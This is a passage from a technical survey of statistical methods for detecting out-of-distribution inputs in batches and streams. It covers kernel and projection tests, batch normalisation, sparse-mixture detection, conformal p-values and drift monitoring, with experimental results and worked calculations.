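| PixelCNN, MNIST (digits) | 0.56, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.05, 0.27, 0.59 | 0.05, 0.29, 0.70 |
| Glow, NotMNIST | 0.08, 0.69, 1.00 | 0.04, 0.37, 1.00 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.00 |
| Glow, MNIST | 0.14, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.17, 0.63, 1.00 | 0.16, 0.21, 0.76 |
| VAE, MNIST | 0.37, 0.94, 0.96 | 0.16, 0.41, 0.64 | 0.05, 0.17, 0.37 |

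PixelCNN gives letters almost the same likelihoods as clothing, so only the kernel tests, MMD and KSD, detect them. Digits have clearly different likelihoods, and the typicality test detects them better because it uses only the likelihood. MMD and KSD do poorly on digits, which surprised Nalisnick and colleagues. Janssen's bound suggests we should expect something like this, because both tests spread their power over many directions.

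MMD's power grew more slowly with batch size than the squared-mean test's does for small shifts. For PixelCNN on digits, MMD's measured power was 0.27 at M = 10 and 0.59 at M = 25. Starting from the value at M = 10, the root-M rule predicts a power of 0.65 at M = 25, while a signal-to-noise ratio that grew in proportion to M would give about 0.97. A kernel whose variation comes mostly from a few directions would produce this slower growth, as would a small set of reference images.

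With Glow, KSD had no power to detect letters at any batch size, possibly because real clothing also differs from the model. If clothing is further from the model than letters are, as measured by KSD, a threshold high enough to accept clothing also accepts letters.

Both kernel tests are slow. MMD takes time proportional to N × M × d and needs training data at test time. KSD takes time proportional to M² × d and needs three gradients of the model. Nalisnick and colleagues judged that both required too much computation for a detector that has to decide in real time, and left them out of their experiments on colour images.

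### Random projections in the latent space of a flow

Jiang and colleagues avoid kernels by reducing each image to a single number in many different ways. Their test works as follows:

1. Use a flow to turn each image in the batch into a latent vector.
2. Draw 50 random directions and project the latent vectors onto each of them.
3. For each direction, compute the KS statistic between the M projected values and a reference distribution.
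4. Average the 50 statistics.

The one-sample version uses the standard Gaussian as its reference distribution, which is correct if the flow is perfect. The two-sample version uses the projected latent vectors of the training images instead.

A theorem by Cuesta-Albertos and colleagues supports the method. Under a mild condition on the moments, two different distributions have different projections onto almost every direction. For example, two coordinates with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8 can look standard Gaussian along either axis, but their variance along one diagonal is 0.2, while a standard Gaussian has variance 1 in every direction.

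The theorem doesn't give the size of the difference, which can be tiny. In the Gaussian example, a shift of length 3 is typically about 0.05 standard deviations along a random direction. A test that summed the squared batch means along 50 random directions would need about 300 inputs to detect the shift, compared with 33 for the full squared-mean test. Jiang and colleagues nevertheless found little benefit from using more than 50 directions, possibly because their images differ in the overall spread of the latent vectors, which can be seen along every direction.

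The next table gives AUROCs with RealNVP trained on CIFAR-10, first for batches of five and then for batches of ten.

| OOD data | Typicality | Gaussian divergence | Projections, one-sample | Projections, two-sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.89, 0.95 | 0.29, 0.35 | 0.88, 0.99 | 0.83, 0.98 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.67, 0.81 | 0.90, 0.99 | 0.76, 0.89 | 0.77, 0.90 |
| LSUN (scenes) | 0.60, 0.70 | 0.72, 0.81 | 0.61, 0.66 | 0.62, 0.70 |

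The Gaussian divergence test, which Yufeng Zhang and co-workers proposed in 2020, fits a Gaussian to the batch's latent vectors and measures its KL divergence from the standard Gaussian. With ten vectors in 3,072 dimensions, the fitted covariance matrix has no inverse, so the divergence is infinite. Jiang and colleagues therefore kept only the squared length of the average latent vector, which makes their version the same as the squared-mean test.

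That explains why the test fails on house numbers. If their latent vectors vary less than those of CIFAR-10 images, their squared mean is smaller too, and a test that rejects only large values ranks the batches wrongly. Lower variance alone would give the same AUROC at every batch size, so the rise from 0.29 to 0.35 suggests that the mean also shifts slightly. The table therefore cannot show how well the full divergence test would perform on larger batches.

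The two-sample projection test is more reliable than the one-sample version. With Glow trained on clothing images and Japanese characters as OOD data, the two-sample test reached an AUROC of 0.97 for batches of five and 1.00 for batches of ten, while the one-sample test scored 0.01 and 0.00. But with Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and scenes as OOD data, the two-sample test's AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.58 as the batch size doubled, while the typicality test's rose from 0.86 to 0.94. Jiang and colleagues also chose how long to train each flow to suit the two-sample test, which favours it in these comparisons.

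Since the two-sample test compares images with images, it can run on raw pixels without a flow. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data and batches of ten, the pixel version reached an AUROC of 0.90 on house numbers and 0.96 on faces, compared with 0.97 and 0.93 for the RealNVP version. The flow mattered more when house numbers were the in-distribution data and CIFAR-10 was out-of-distribution, raising the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.98.

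### Batch normalisation

Some neural networks already compute statistics of the whole batch. A batch-normalisation layer subtracts the batch mean from its values, divides by the batch's standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset. After training, the network normally switches to evaluation mode and uses stored averages from the training data instead.

Song, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization*, left generative models in training mode, so that each image's likelihood depended on the rest of its batch. For a RealNVP trained on CIFAR-10, switching from evaluation mode to training mode raised bits per dimension only from 3.48 to 3.51 for in-distribution images, but from 2.44 to 11.10 for images of house numbers. The switch therefore took the house numbers from likelier than the CIFAR-10 images to far less likely.

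The effect is large, but the explanation is incomplete. Song and colleagues give a two-dimensional example in which normalisation stretches a narrow OOD distribution and lowers its average log-likelihood from −1.92 to −2.38. But the same formula gives in-distribution points an average of about −2.84, so the OOD batch still has the higher likelihood. The example also sets the learned scale to 1, whereas maximising the likelihood would set it to 0 and remove the effect.

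Their detector computes an image's likelihood in batches of 10 per cent test images and 90 per cent training images, and again with the proportions reversed. The score is the difference between the two likelihoods. With RealNVP trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 1.00 on house numbers, 0.98 on ImageNet and 0.99 on scenes, compared with 0.07, 0.51 and 0.70 for the plain likelihood. With PixelCNN++, the AUROC on ImageNet was 0.89.

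These AUROCs are for individual images, but each image's score depends on dozens of others from the same source, so the AUROCs are not comparable with single-input results. Jiang and colleagues note that all the experiments used a batch size of 64, so they don't show how the method performs on small batches. The method also needs a network with batch-normalisation layers. Glow uses a different kind of normalisation, and Song and colleagues had to switch to an implementation of PixelCNN++ that has these layers.

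*DisCoPatch* (Caetano, Viviers and colleagues, 2025), a more recent detector, obtains its batch from a single image. It cuts random 64 × 64 pixel patches from a 256 × 256 image and passes them together through a network whose normalisation layers always use the current batch's statistics. The network learns to tell real patches from the output of a VAE, which both reconstructs real patches and generates new ones. The reconstructions lack fine detail, so the network learns to detect changes such as blur.

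Caetano and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.955 for detecting corrupted ImageNet photographs and 0.950 on benchmarks of unfamiliar but similar images. Patches provide more information than the altered copies that Jiang and colleagues made of one image, because each patch shows a different part of the scene. Blur or noise affects every patch. But the training batches mix patches from many images, so an ordinary photograph with little variety could also have unusual batch statistics.

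### Detection rates from 10 to 10,000 inputs

Rabanser and colleagues made the classic measurement of how whole-batch tests improve with batch size. They altered the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets in ten ways, including adding noise, rotating images and removing one class, and ran many combinations of features and tests at α = 0.05. The table gives the share of changes that three of these combinations detected.

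| Batch size M | Classifier outputs, KS with Bonferroni | Autoencoder features, MMD | Domain classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| 50 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| 500 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| 1,000 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| 10,000 | 0.79 | not run | 0.67 |

The most successful method applied the KS test to the ten class probabilities from an ordinary image classifier. Another method used an untrained autoencoder, a network that compresses images. A third trained a domain classifier to distinguish test inputs from reference inputs, and flagged the batch as out-of-distribution if the classifier was right about new examples more often than chance would allow. This method does badly on small batches because training uses half of the data.

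Average detection rates rise slowly because they combine very different changes. The test using the classifier's outputs detected large changes in 54 per cent of runs at M = 20 and 96 per cent at M = 1,000. It detected small changes in none of the runs at M = 20 and in 54 per cent at M = 10,000. Even at M = 10,000, it detected the faintest noise in only 10 per cent of runs. Some of the altered batches also contained mostly unaltered images.

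Tests from 2026 reach high power with far fewer inputs, though on different problems. The model behind the likelihood-vector test of K and colleagues is a probabilistic circuit, which builds a distribution over all variables by mixing and multiplying distributions over smaller groups. Its structure allows exact calculation of the vector's mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. At α = 0.05, the test rejects when the distance between μ and the batch's average exceeds

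√( tr Σ/M + (1.645/M)·√(2 tr Σ²) ).

Here tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The threshold needs no reference inputs and no simulation. On the five tabular datasets, the powers were:

| Batch size M | Circuit test | MMD |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| 50 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Both tests need several inputs to work. On single digits from the reduced MNIST images, typicality had a power of 0.62 and the circuit test 0.42, but at M = 10 typicality had 0.94 and the circuit test 0.997. The circuit test can also show where a change lies, because each part of the circuit covers known variables. When a model of zeros was tested on eights, the parts with the largest differences covered the centre of the image, where an eight has a stroke and a zero does not.

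The small lead over MMD is weak evidence that the circuit test is more powerful. K and colleagues could have generated any number of reference samples from the model but gave MMD only M, which roughly doubled the variance of the comparison. In the paper's table comparing choices of circuit parts, the circuit test has a power of only 0.37 at M = 10 for what appears to be the same set-up.

*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) detects adversarial examples, a kind of OOD input in which an image is altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. It combines two statistics computed from the classifier's features. One compares how widely the features spread in the batch and in the reference set. The other compares how the features respond to random noise added to each image. The next table gives powers at α = 0.05 for adversarial CIFAR-10 images in which no pixel value changed by more than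 4 on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Batch size M | MMD, one kernel | MMD, several kernels | Spread only | USAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

USAD does better here because its designers knew how adversarial examples change features. These attacks mainly change the spread, while MMD mainly detects a shift of the mean. Similarly, typicality needed four inputs to detect a change in variance that MMD needed about 150 to detect. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that USAD is not designed for changes that shift the mean without affecting the two statistics it uses.

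An attacker who knows the statistic can also design attacks that it detects less often. An attack designed to keep the spread normal reduced the spread statistic's power at M = 10 from 1.00 to 0.19, and its power was only 0.61 at M = 50. An attack aimed at the full USAD statistic reduced its power to 0.82 at M = 10, but detection was nearly perfect with 20 images.

### Limits set by the reference data

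When a detector knows P only from N reference inputs, a larger batch eventually stops helping. Suppose that the test compares the mean score of the batch with that of the reference set, and that the scores have variance 1. The difference between the two means has variance 1/M + 1/N, so the formula for power becomes

power = Φ(δ/√(1/M + 1/N) − 2.326)

at α = 0.01. However large M is, the power cannot exceed Φ(δ√N − 2.326), which is what a batch of N inputs would give if P were known exactly. For a standardised gap δ of 0.1, the powers are:

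| Batch size M | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 | P known exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 10,000 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| No limit | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The KS test has the same limit. With 1,000 reference inputs, its tolerance at α = 0.01 never falls below 0.05, however large the batch is, so it will usually miss a change that moves no more than a few per cent of the scores past any given value. Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem in their consistency theorems by letting the reference set grow in proportion to the batch.

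Reusing one reference set for every batch is also a problem, because the set's sampling error never averages out. A permutation test keeps the false-alarm rate at α on average over possible reference sets, but a deployed detector usually has only one. If M and N are equal and the reference mean is two standard errors too low, a test for high scores with α = 0.01 wrongly rejects about 10 per cent of in-distribution batches. When M is much larger than N, about one reference set in a hundred causes the detector to reject nearly every batch.

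### Limits set by an imperfect model

Replacing the reference data with a model removes the sampling error, because a detector can draw unlimited samples from the model or calculate its averages exactly. But large batches then expose the model's errors, as they did with the typicality test.

In the same experiments by K and colleagues, both tests had a target false-alarm rate of 0.05. On real in-distribution batches, MMD's rate was 0.07 at M = 10, 0.17 at M = 100, 0.68 at M = 500 and 0.81 at M = 1,000. The circuit test's rates at the same values of M were 0.07, 0.09, 0.14 and 0.18. Both tests stayed close to the target on batches sampled from the model, so model error caused the rise.

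Error in the model limits the batch size it can support. Suppose the model's mean score is wrong by b standard deviations, in the same direction as the change that the detector looks for. A test designed for a 1% false-alarm rate then has an actual rate of Φ(b√M − 2.326), which reaches 0.09 when the batch size M is 1/b². Detecting a gap of δ standard deviations with a power of 0.9 takes about 13/δ² inputs, so the detector can reach that power while keeping false alarms to 0.09 only if δ is at least about 3.6 times b. With b = 0.02, batches should not exceed 2,500 inputs, and the detector cannot reliably find changes smaller than about 0.07 standard deviations. An error of this size is typical of a mean estimated from about 2,500 reference inputs.

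Setting the threshold from real held-out data restores the false-alarm rate, but the test then misses OOD data that lie as close to the model as the real data do. Comparing the batch with real reference inputs, as the two-sample projection test does, avoids this problem because any error in the flow affects both samples.

Even real reference data can fail to match in-distribution test data. The tests of Rabanser and colleagues detected a difference between the official training and test images of MNIST, although the split is supposedly random. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, and those in the test set are rounder and more centred. A KS test on the pixels of the sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the corrected threshold of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵. The difference did not harm the classifier, but a detector that used the training images as its reference would flag any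 sufficiently large batch of the test images.

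## Batches in which only some inputs are out-of-distribution

A batch rarely consists entirely of out-of-distribution inputs. Suppose that each input independently comes from Q with probability π, the contamination fraction, and otherwise comes from P. The M inputs are then independent draws from the mixture (1 − π)P + πQ, so the problem is still to distinguish P from a single alternative distribution. But the total variation distance between the mixture and P is only π times the distance between Q and P, so rare contamination is hard to detect even when each out-of-distribution input is easy to recognize.

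### How contamination dilutes an average

Take the earlier Gaussian scores, with variance 1 and a mean of 0 under P and δ under Q. The mean score in a contaminated batch is πδ. The variance of a score rises to 1 + π(1 − π)δ², because inputs now differ in whether they are foreign. A test of the average at α = 0.01 therefore reaches a power of 0.9 when

πδ√M = 2.326 + 1.282√(1 + π(1 − π)δ²).

With δ = 2, the required batch size is about 4 if all inputs are out-of-distribution, 18 if half are, 1,400 if 5 per cent are and 33,000 if 1 per cent are. When the out-of-distribution fraction π is small, the required size is roughly 13/(π²δ²), so halving π quadruples it.

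That formula assumes that a larger batch contains proportionally more foreign inputs. Adding only ordinary inputs lowers the test's power. Ten foreign inputs with δ = 2 raise the sum of the scores by 20, while the standard deviation of the sum grows as √M. The test is almost certain to reject a batch of just those ten, but its power falls to 0.37 when they are in a batch of 100 and to 0.05 in a batch of 1,000.

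### Giving extreme scores more weight

An average treats a score of 4 as twice the evidence of a score of 2. The likelihood-ratio test gives each score x a weight of

log(1 − π + π·e^(δx − δ²/2)).

For π = 0.05 and δ = 2, this is −0.04 at x = 0, 0.28 at x = 2 and 3.05 at x = 4, so a score of 4 counts eleven times as much as a score of 2. When foreign inputs are rare, a moderately high score most likely comes from P, and only extreme scores are strong evidence of contamination.

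The weights depend on π and δ, which the designer seldom knows, but two older methods also emphasise extreme scores. Both use each input's p-value, which is the probability that an in-distribution input would score at least as high. Fisher's method, which Bergamin and colleagues used to combine two statistics, can also combine inputs. It compares the sum of −2 log p over the batch with a chi-squared distribution with 2M degrees of freedom. The other method uses only the maximum score, or equivalently the smallest p-value.

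The next table gives the approximate batch sizes for a power of 0.9 at α = 0.01 when P is known.

| Foreign share π | Gap δ | Average | Fisher's method | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 4 | 4 | 25 |
| 50% | 2 | 18 | 13 | 115 |
| 5% | 2 | 1,400 | 640 | 33,000 |
| 1% | 2 | 33,000 | 13,000 | 3.5 million |
| 5% | 4 | 400 | 130 | 70 |
| 1% | 4 | 8,600 | 1,900 | 500 |

The maximum does best when out-of-distribution inputs are few but stand out clearly. With δ = 2 it does very badly, because the highest of several thousand in-distribution scores is usually well above 2 and the threshold has to be higher still. Fisher's method beats the average in every mixed case here because −log p rises faster than the score.

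### Higher criticism

A third approach counts how many p-values are small. John Tukey introduced it in 1976 with a story retold in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004). A young psychologist runs 250 tests and finds 11 significant at the 5 per cent level, fewer than the 12.5 expected by chance alone. Tukey proposed standardising the difference between the observed and expected counts. Here the result is −0.43, while a value of 2 or more would suggest that some of the effects were real.

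Donoho and Jin replaced the single 5 per cent level with a search over all levels a up to some limit, usually ½:

HC = largest value of √M · (share of p-values below a − a) / √(a(1 − a)).

This is the higher criticism statistic. It needs no estimate of π or δ, because it searches for the threshold at which the excess is clearest. When the foreign inputs are rare and weak, the most informative threshold in a large batch is near 2δ, even though foreign scores are most common around δ. Few foreign scores exceed 2δ, but in-distribution scores become rare even faster as the threshold rises.

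If the smallest p-value happens to be tiny, the statistic becomes huge even in a clean batch. Donoho and Jin therefore recommend ignoring p-values below 1/M. In simulations reported in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2014), this lowers the critical value for 1,000 inputs at α = 0.01 from 10.08 to 3.95.

With that critical value, higher criticism needs at most about 1,100 inputs for π = 0.05 and δ = 2, and at most about 1,500 for π = 0.01 and δ = 4. Fisher's method does better in the first case and the maximum does better in the second, but higher criticism has the advantage of doing reasonably well in both.

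### The detection boundary

Donoho and Jin describe how rare and how weak the foreign inputs can be before detection becomes impossible. They let both quantities change with the batch size:

π = M^(−β) and δ = √(2r log M), with β between ½ and 1 and r between 0 and 1.

A larger β makes foreign inputs rarer, and a larger r makes them stand out more. When β is above ½, a batch has fewer than √M foreign inputs, so their effect on an average disappears as M grows. When r is below 1, a typical foreign score is lower than the highest in-distribution score, which is about √(2 log M).

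The detection boundary has two branches:

- ρ(β) = β − ½, for β between ½ and ¾;
- ρ(β) = (1 − √(1 − β))², for β between ¾ and 1.

If r is above ρ(β), the sum of the likelihood-ratio test's two error rates tends to 0 as M grows. If r is below ρ(β), the sum tends to 1 for every test, so none does better than guessing. Ingster had found this boundary earlier. Donoho and Jin proved that higher criticism, which does not require knowing β or r, succeeds everywhere above it.

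The two branches come from counting scores above a threshold √(2q log M). Ignoring slowly varying factors, the number of foreign scores above it is M^(1 − β − (√q − √r)²), and the random variation in the number of in-distribution scores above it is M^((1 − q)/2). The ratio of the first to the second is largest at q = 4r, a threshold of 2δ, and it grows with M if r is above β − ½. But once r exceeds ¼, that threshold is higher than almost any in-distribution score. The best threshold is then at the edge of the in-distribution scores, q = 1, which gives the second branch.

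The maximum depends only on that edge, so the second formula is its boundary for every β. The maximum matches higher criticism when contamination is very rare (β of ¾ or more) and does worse when β is smaller. Fisher's method fails throughout this region because π falls faster than 1/√M. It does well in the table because π stays fixed there as M grows.

The boundary is a poor guide at ordinary batch sizes. If 250 of a million inputs are foreign, β is 0.6 and the boundary is at r = 0.1, or δ = 1.66. At that δ, even the most favourable threshold gives an excess of only about 0.6 standard deviations. Donoho and Jin acknowledge that the required samples can be enormous. For β = ½ and r = 0.05, which is above the boundary, they calculate an expected excess of 1.64 standard deviations with a million inputs and 2.29 with ten billion. The latter is still below the value of about 2.50 that, by their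 large-sample formula, the statistic reaches in a clean batch of ten billion.

### Detecting a share without identifying its members

Even above the detection boundary, it may be impossible to tell which inputs are foreign. About half of the foreign scores, or M^(1 − β)/2, exceed δ, but so do roughly M^(1 − r) in-distribution scores. Foreign inputs are the majority among the scores above δ only if r is greater than β, so a detector can pick out most of the foreign inputs only in that case. For the million inputs with 250 foreign ones, this requires a δ of about 4.1, compared with 1.66 for detection.

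If r lies between the boundary for the maximum and β, a stricter threshold can isolate a few of the most extreme out-of-distribution inputs but misses most of the rest. If r is below the boundary for the maximum, even the highest scores come mostly from in-distribution inputs. In part of that region, higher criticism can still detect that the batch contains out-of-distribution inputs, but no individual input can be identified as out-of-distribution from its score.

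In one simulation, Donoho and Jin put 1,000 foreign scores with δ = 2 among a million, and the values of higher criticism were well separated from those for clean batches. In such a batch, about 22,700 in-distribution scores and 500 foreign ones exceed 2. By Bayes' rule, a score must be above 4.45 for its input to be more likely foreign than in-distribution. About seven of the 1,000 foreign inputs score that high, as do about four in-distribution ones.

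A larger batch provides more evidence about π, but once P, Q and π are known, the other inputs provide no evidence about whether a particular input is out-of-distribution. Detecting that a batch contains out-of-distribution inputs therefore becomes easier as M grows, while the accuracy of identifying those inputs soon reaches a limit set by how much the two score distributions overlap.

### P-values from reference data

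To flag individual inputs, a detector needs a p-value for each one. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, calculate it from N reference inputs that played no part in training:

p = (1 + number of reference inputs that score at least as foreign) / (N + 1).

If a new input comes from P, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the N + 1 scores. The probability that p is at most 0.01 is therefore at most 0.01, whichever scoring function is used and whatever P is. A bad scoring function reduces power but doesn't raise the false-alarm rate.

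As with a permutation test, this guarantee holds on average over possible reference sets. With N = 999 and a nominal rate of 0.01, the false-alarm rate varies between sets with a standard deviation of 0.003. Bates and colleagues note that a true rate above 0.015 is quite possible even with 1,600 reference inputs.

Using the same reference set for all inputs also makes the p-values depend on one another. If the reference scores happen to be low, every new input looks a little too foreign. The correlation between two in-distribution p-values is only 1/(N + 2), but Fisher's method adds up M of them. Bates and colleagues prove that for large samples its false-alarm rate is

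1 − Φ(z/√(1 + M/N)),

where z is the usual critical value, such as 2.326 for α = 0.01. When M equals N, the rate is 0.05 instead of 0.01. With α = 0.05 and three times as many test inputs as reference inputs, it is 0.205, and for one reference set in ten it exceeds 0.717. To correct this, the detector can require the excess of the Fisher statistic over its expected value, 2M, to be √(1 + M/N) times as large as usual.

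*Distribution-Free Tests for Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (2013) points out that higher criticism also assumes a known null distribution. If p-values are instead computed from N reference inputs, none can be below 1/(N + 1), so the detector cannot distinguish between inputs that are more extreme than all the reference inputs.

### Choosing which inputs to flag

Flagging every input with a p-value below 0.05 works badly when foreign inputs are rare. If a batch of 100 contains five foreign inputs, this rule wrongly flags about five of the other 95, so half or more of the flags are wrong. The Bonferroni correction limits the probability of even one false flag, but at α = 0.05 it requires a p-value of at most 0.0005, which cannot occur with fewer than 1,999 reference inputs.

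The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is a compromise. It controls the false-discovery rate, which is the expected share of in-distribution inputs among those flagged, counted as zero if there are no flags. Suppose that the batch has 100 inputs, N is 999 and the target rate is 10 per cent. The procedure is:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the k-th smallest with k × 0.1/100, or 0.001k.
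3. Find the largest k for which the p-value is no greater than this limit.
4. Flag the k inputs with the smallest p-values.

Suppose the five smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.003, 0.003, 0.004 and 0.013, with the rest spread fairly evenly up to 1. The limits for these five are 0.001, 0.002, 0.003, 0.004 and 0.005. The fourth p-value meets its limit and no later one does, so the procedure flags four inputs. It flags the second input even though that input's p-value, 0.003, is above its limit of 0.002, because the procedure finds the largest k for which the kth p-value meets its limit and flags the first k inputs.

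*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) identifies dependence between the p-values as the main difficulty in applying such procedures. Bates and colleagues prove that, despite this dependence, the false-discovery rate is at most the target times the share of in-distribution inputs, because a chance fluctuation in the reference set moves all the p-values in the same direction. With a target of 10 per cent and 95 in-distribution inputs among 100, the bound is 9.5 per cent.

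The 9.5 per cent is an average over many batches and reference sets, so it doesn't mean that each of the four flagged inputs has a 90 per cent chance of being foreign. In any one batch, none of the four flags could be wrong, or all of them. In a batch with no foreign inputs, any flag makes the share of wrong flags 100 per cent, so the guarantee means that at most one such batch in ten gets a flag.

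Bates and colleagues offer adjusted p-values that are valid for at least 90 per cent of reference sets, a stronger guarantee that a user with only one reference set may want. With 1,000 reference inputs, one version of the adjustment raises the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to 0.0046, so the procedure would flag nothing in the example above.

### What a rejected batch implies about its members

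Rejecting a batch is evidence that it contains out-of-distribution inputs, but does not identify them. If 5 of 100 inputs are out-of-distribution and the system discards the whole batch, it loses 95 in-distribution inputs. Accepting a batch does not show that every input is in-distribution either, since a test of the average usually accepts a batch with one out-of-distribution input.

A batch test can reliably detect the presence of foreign inputs even when few of them can be identified individually. In a batch of 1,000 inputs, with 5 per cent foreign, δ = 2 and P known, Fisher's method rejects the batch about 98 per cent of the time at α = 0.01. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, with a target false discovery rate of 10 per cent, identifies only about five of the 50 foreign inputs, because a score must exceed about 3.25 to be flagged. In a batch of a million, it would still identify only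 about a tenth of the foreign inputs. With δ = 4, it would identify about 92 per cent.

A system can run the batch test first and then flag individual inputs only in the batches that the test rejects. However, if it flags them with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, the share of wrong flags within those batches can exceed the target, because the procedure's guarantee is an average over all batches, including those that the batch test accepted.

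Zhou and colleagues suggest a similar division of labour for USAD, their batch test for adversarial images. USAD's statistics split into one contribution from each input, so a system can rank the inputs in a rejected batch by their contributions and examine the largest first. USAD offers no guarantee for individual inputs.

### Experiments with mixed batches

The same team mixed adversarial and clean CIFAR-10 images in batches of 50. The table gives the share of batches that each test rejected at a target false-alarm rate of 0.05.

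| Adversarial share | MMD, one kernel | MMD, several kernels | Spread only | USAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 60% | 0.34 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 40% | 0.20 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 20% | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| 0% | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

Three of the four tests look equally good when every input in the batch is out-of-distribution, and they differ only when in-distribution inputs are mixed in. When 20 per cent of the inputs are out-of-distribution, USAD does worse than the spread statistic alone, so its second statistic adds more noise than evidence on this attack.

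A separate experiment used a stronger attack, smaller shares and only 100 reference images. USAD's rejection rates were:

| Adversarial share | M = 50 | M = 100 | M = 200 | M = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| 5% | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| 2% | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

Zhou and colleagues derive the same square law as for the average, in which halving the adversarial share requires about four times the effective sample size to keep the same miss rate. The effective sample size is NM/(N + M), where N is the number of reference images and M is the number of test images. With N = 100, increasing M from 50 to 1,000 raises the effective size only from 33 to 91. USAD would need an effective size of about 133 to have the same power at a 5 per cent adversarial share as it has at 10 per cent with 50 test images. No test batch is large enough to reach that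 with 100 reference images, because the effective size is always less than N.

The paper concludes that there is no universal minimum share of adversarial images needed to detect an attack, because detection also depends on the batch size and the strength of the attack. It also notes that single-input detectors struggle with rare attacks, because false alarms can easily outnumber the adversarial images.

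Their formula also implies that the spread statistic can miss a mixed batch even when it would detect a fully adversarial one. Mixing two groups with different means adds spread. If adversarial images are less spread out than clean ones, this added spread can cancel the reduction at some proportion of adversarial images.

Song and colleagues varied the share of test images in their batch-normalisation experiments, always in batches of 64. They compared each image's likelihood in evaluation mode with its likelihood in a batch filled up with training images. For RealNVP trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROCs were:

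| OOD images | 15% test images | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ImageNet | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| LSUN (scenes) | 0.77 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

They take this as evidence that the method works when only a small part of the test data is OOD. The experiment doesn't show that, because the detector itself did the mixing. It knew which images were under test, and all of them came from one source. In a contaminated test set, in-distribution images would share batches with foreign ones, and the shifted batch statistics would change their likelihoods too. The results do show how quickly the signal fades when about ten foreign images share a batch with 54 familiar ones. (The paper's figures for a VAE at 50 per cent are identical to those it reports elsewhere for a rival method, so they are probably a copying error.)

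### Control over the grouping

A batch's contamination fraction π depends on how the inputs are divided into batches. Suppose that 20 of 2,000 inputs are out-of-distribution with δ = 2, and that the detector averages scores in batches of 100 at α = 0.01. If all 20 fall into one batch, that batch has π = 0.2 and the test rejects it with a probability of about 0.95. If each of the 20 batches contains one, π is 0.01 and the power for each batch is 0.017, barely above the false-alarm rate.

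A defender can therefore raise π by grouping inputs that probably share a source, and an attacker can lower it by spreading out-of-distribution inputs among in-distribution ones. But the defender must choose the groups without looking at the scores, because the test would reject a batch of the 100 highest-scoring inputs even if all 2,000 inputs were in-distribution.

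## Detection on a stream of inputs

A deployed model receives inputs one after another, and the change from P to Q can begin at any of them. The simplest detector applies a batch test to a window of the most recent M inputs. M determines the detection delay as well as the power, because the window's average changes only as new inputs replace old ones.

### Windows and delay

Suppose that the scores are independent Gaussians with variance 1 and that their mean rises from 0 to δ. After k inputs from Q, the average of a window of M inputs has risen by kδ/M, or kδ/√M of its standard deviations. At α = 0.01, a test of that window has a power of Φ(kδ/√M − 2.326), which reaches 0.9 when

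k = 3.61√M/δ.

If this number exceeds M, the window is too short to reach a power of 0.9. The table gives k for three window lengths, with the highest attainable power in brackets where the window is too short.

| Window length M | δ = 2 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | never (0.23) | never (0.02) |
| 100 | 18 | 72 | never (0.09) |
| 2,000 | 81 | 323 | 1,610 |

Short windows miss small shifts, and long windows react late to large shifts because old inputs dilute the new ones. A detector can run several windows of different lengths at once, but each window adds false alarms.

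### The cost of testing repeatedly

A false-alarm rate of 0.01 applies to one test. If the detector tests 1,000 separate windows of in-distribution inputs, it raises 10 false alarms on average, and the probability of at least one is 0.99996. Testing a sliding window after every input creates even more chances for a false alarm.

Repeatedly testing all the data so far has the same problem. The average of M in-distribution scores gets closer to its expected value as M grows, but its distance from that value, measured in standard deviations of the average, keeps fluctuating and eventually crosses any fixed threshold. In *When Your Model Stops Working*, Farran (2026) calls this a "fundamental trap" for people who monitor deployed models.

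Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, measured false alarms from a check common in industry, a z-test on a rolling window repeated after each observation. At a nominal false-alarm rate of 0.05, the test raised an alarm on 75 per cent of streams in which nothing changed. On streams that did change, 16 of its 60 detections came before the change.

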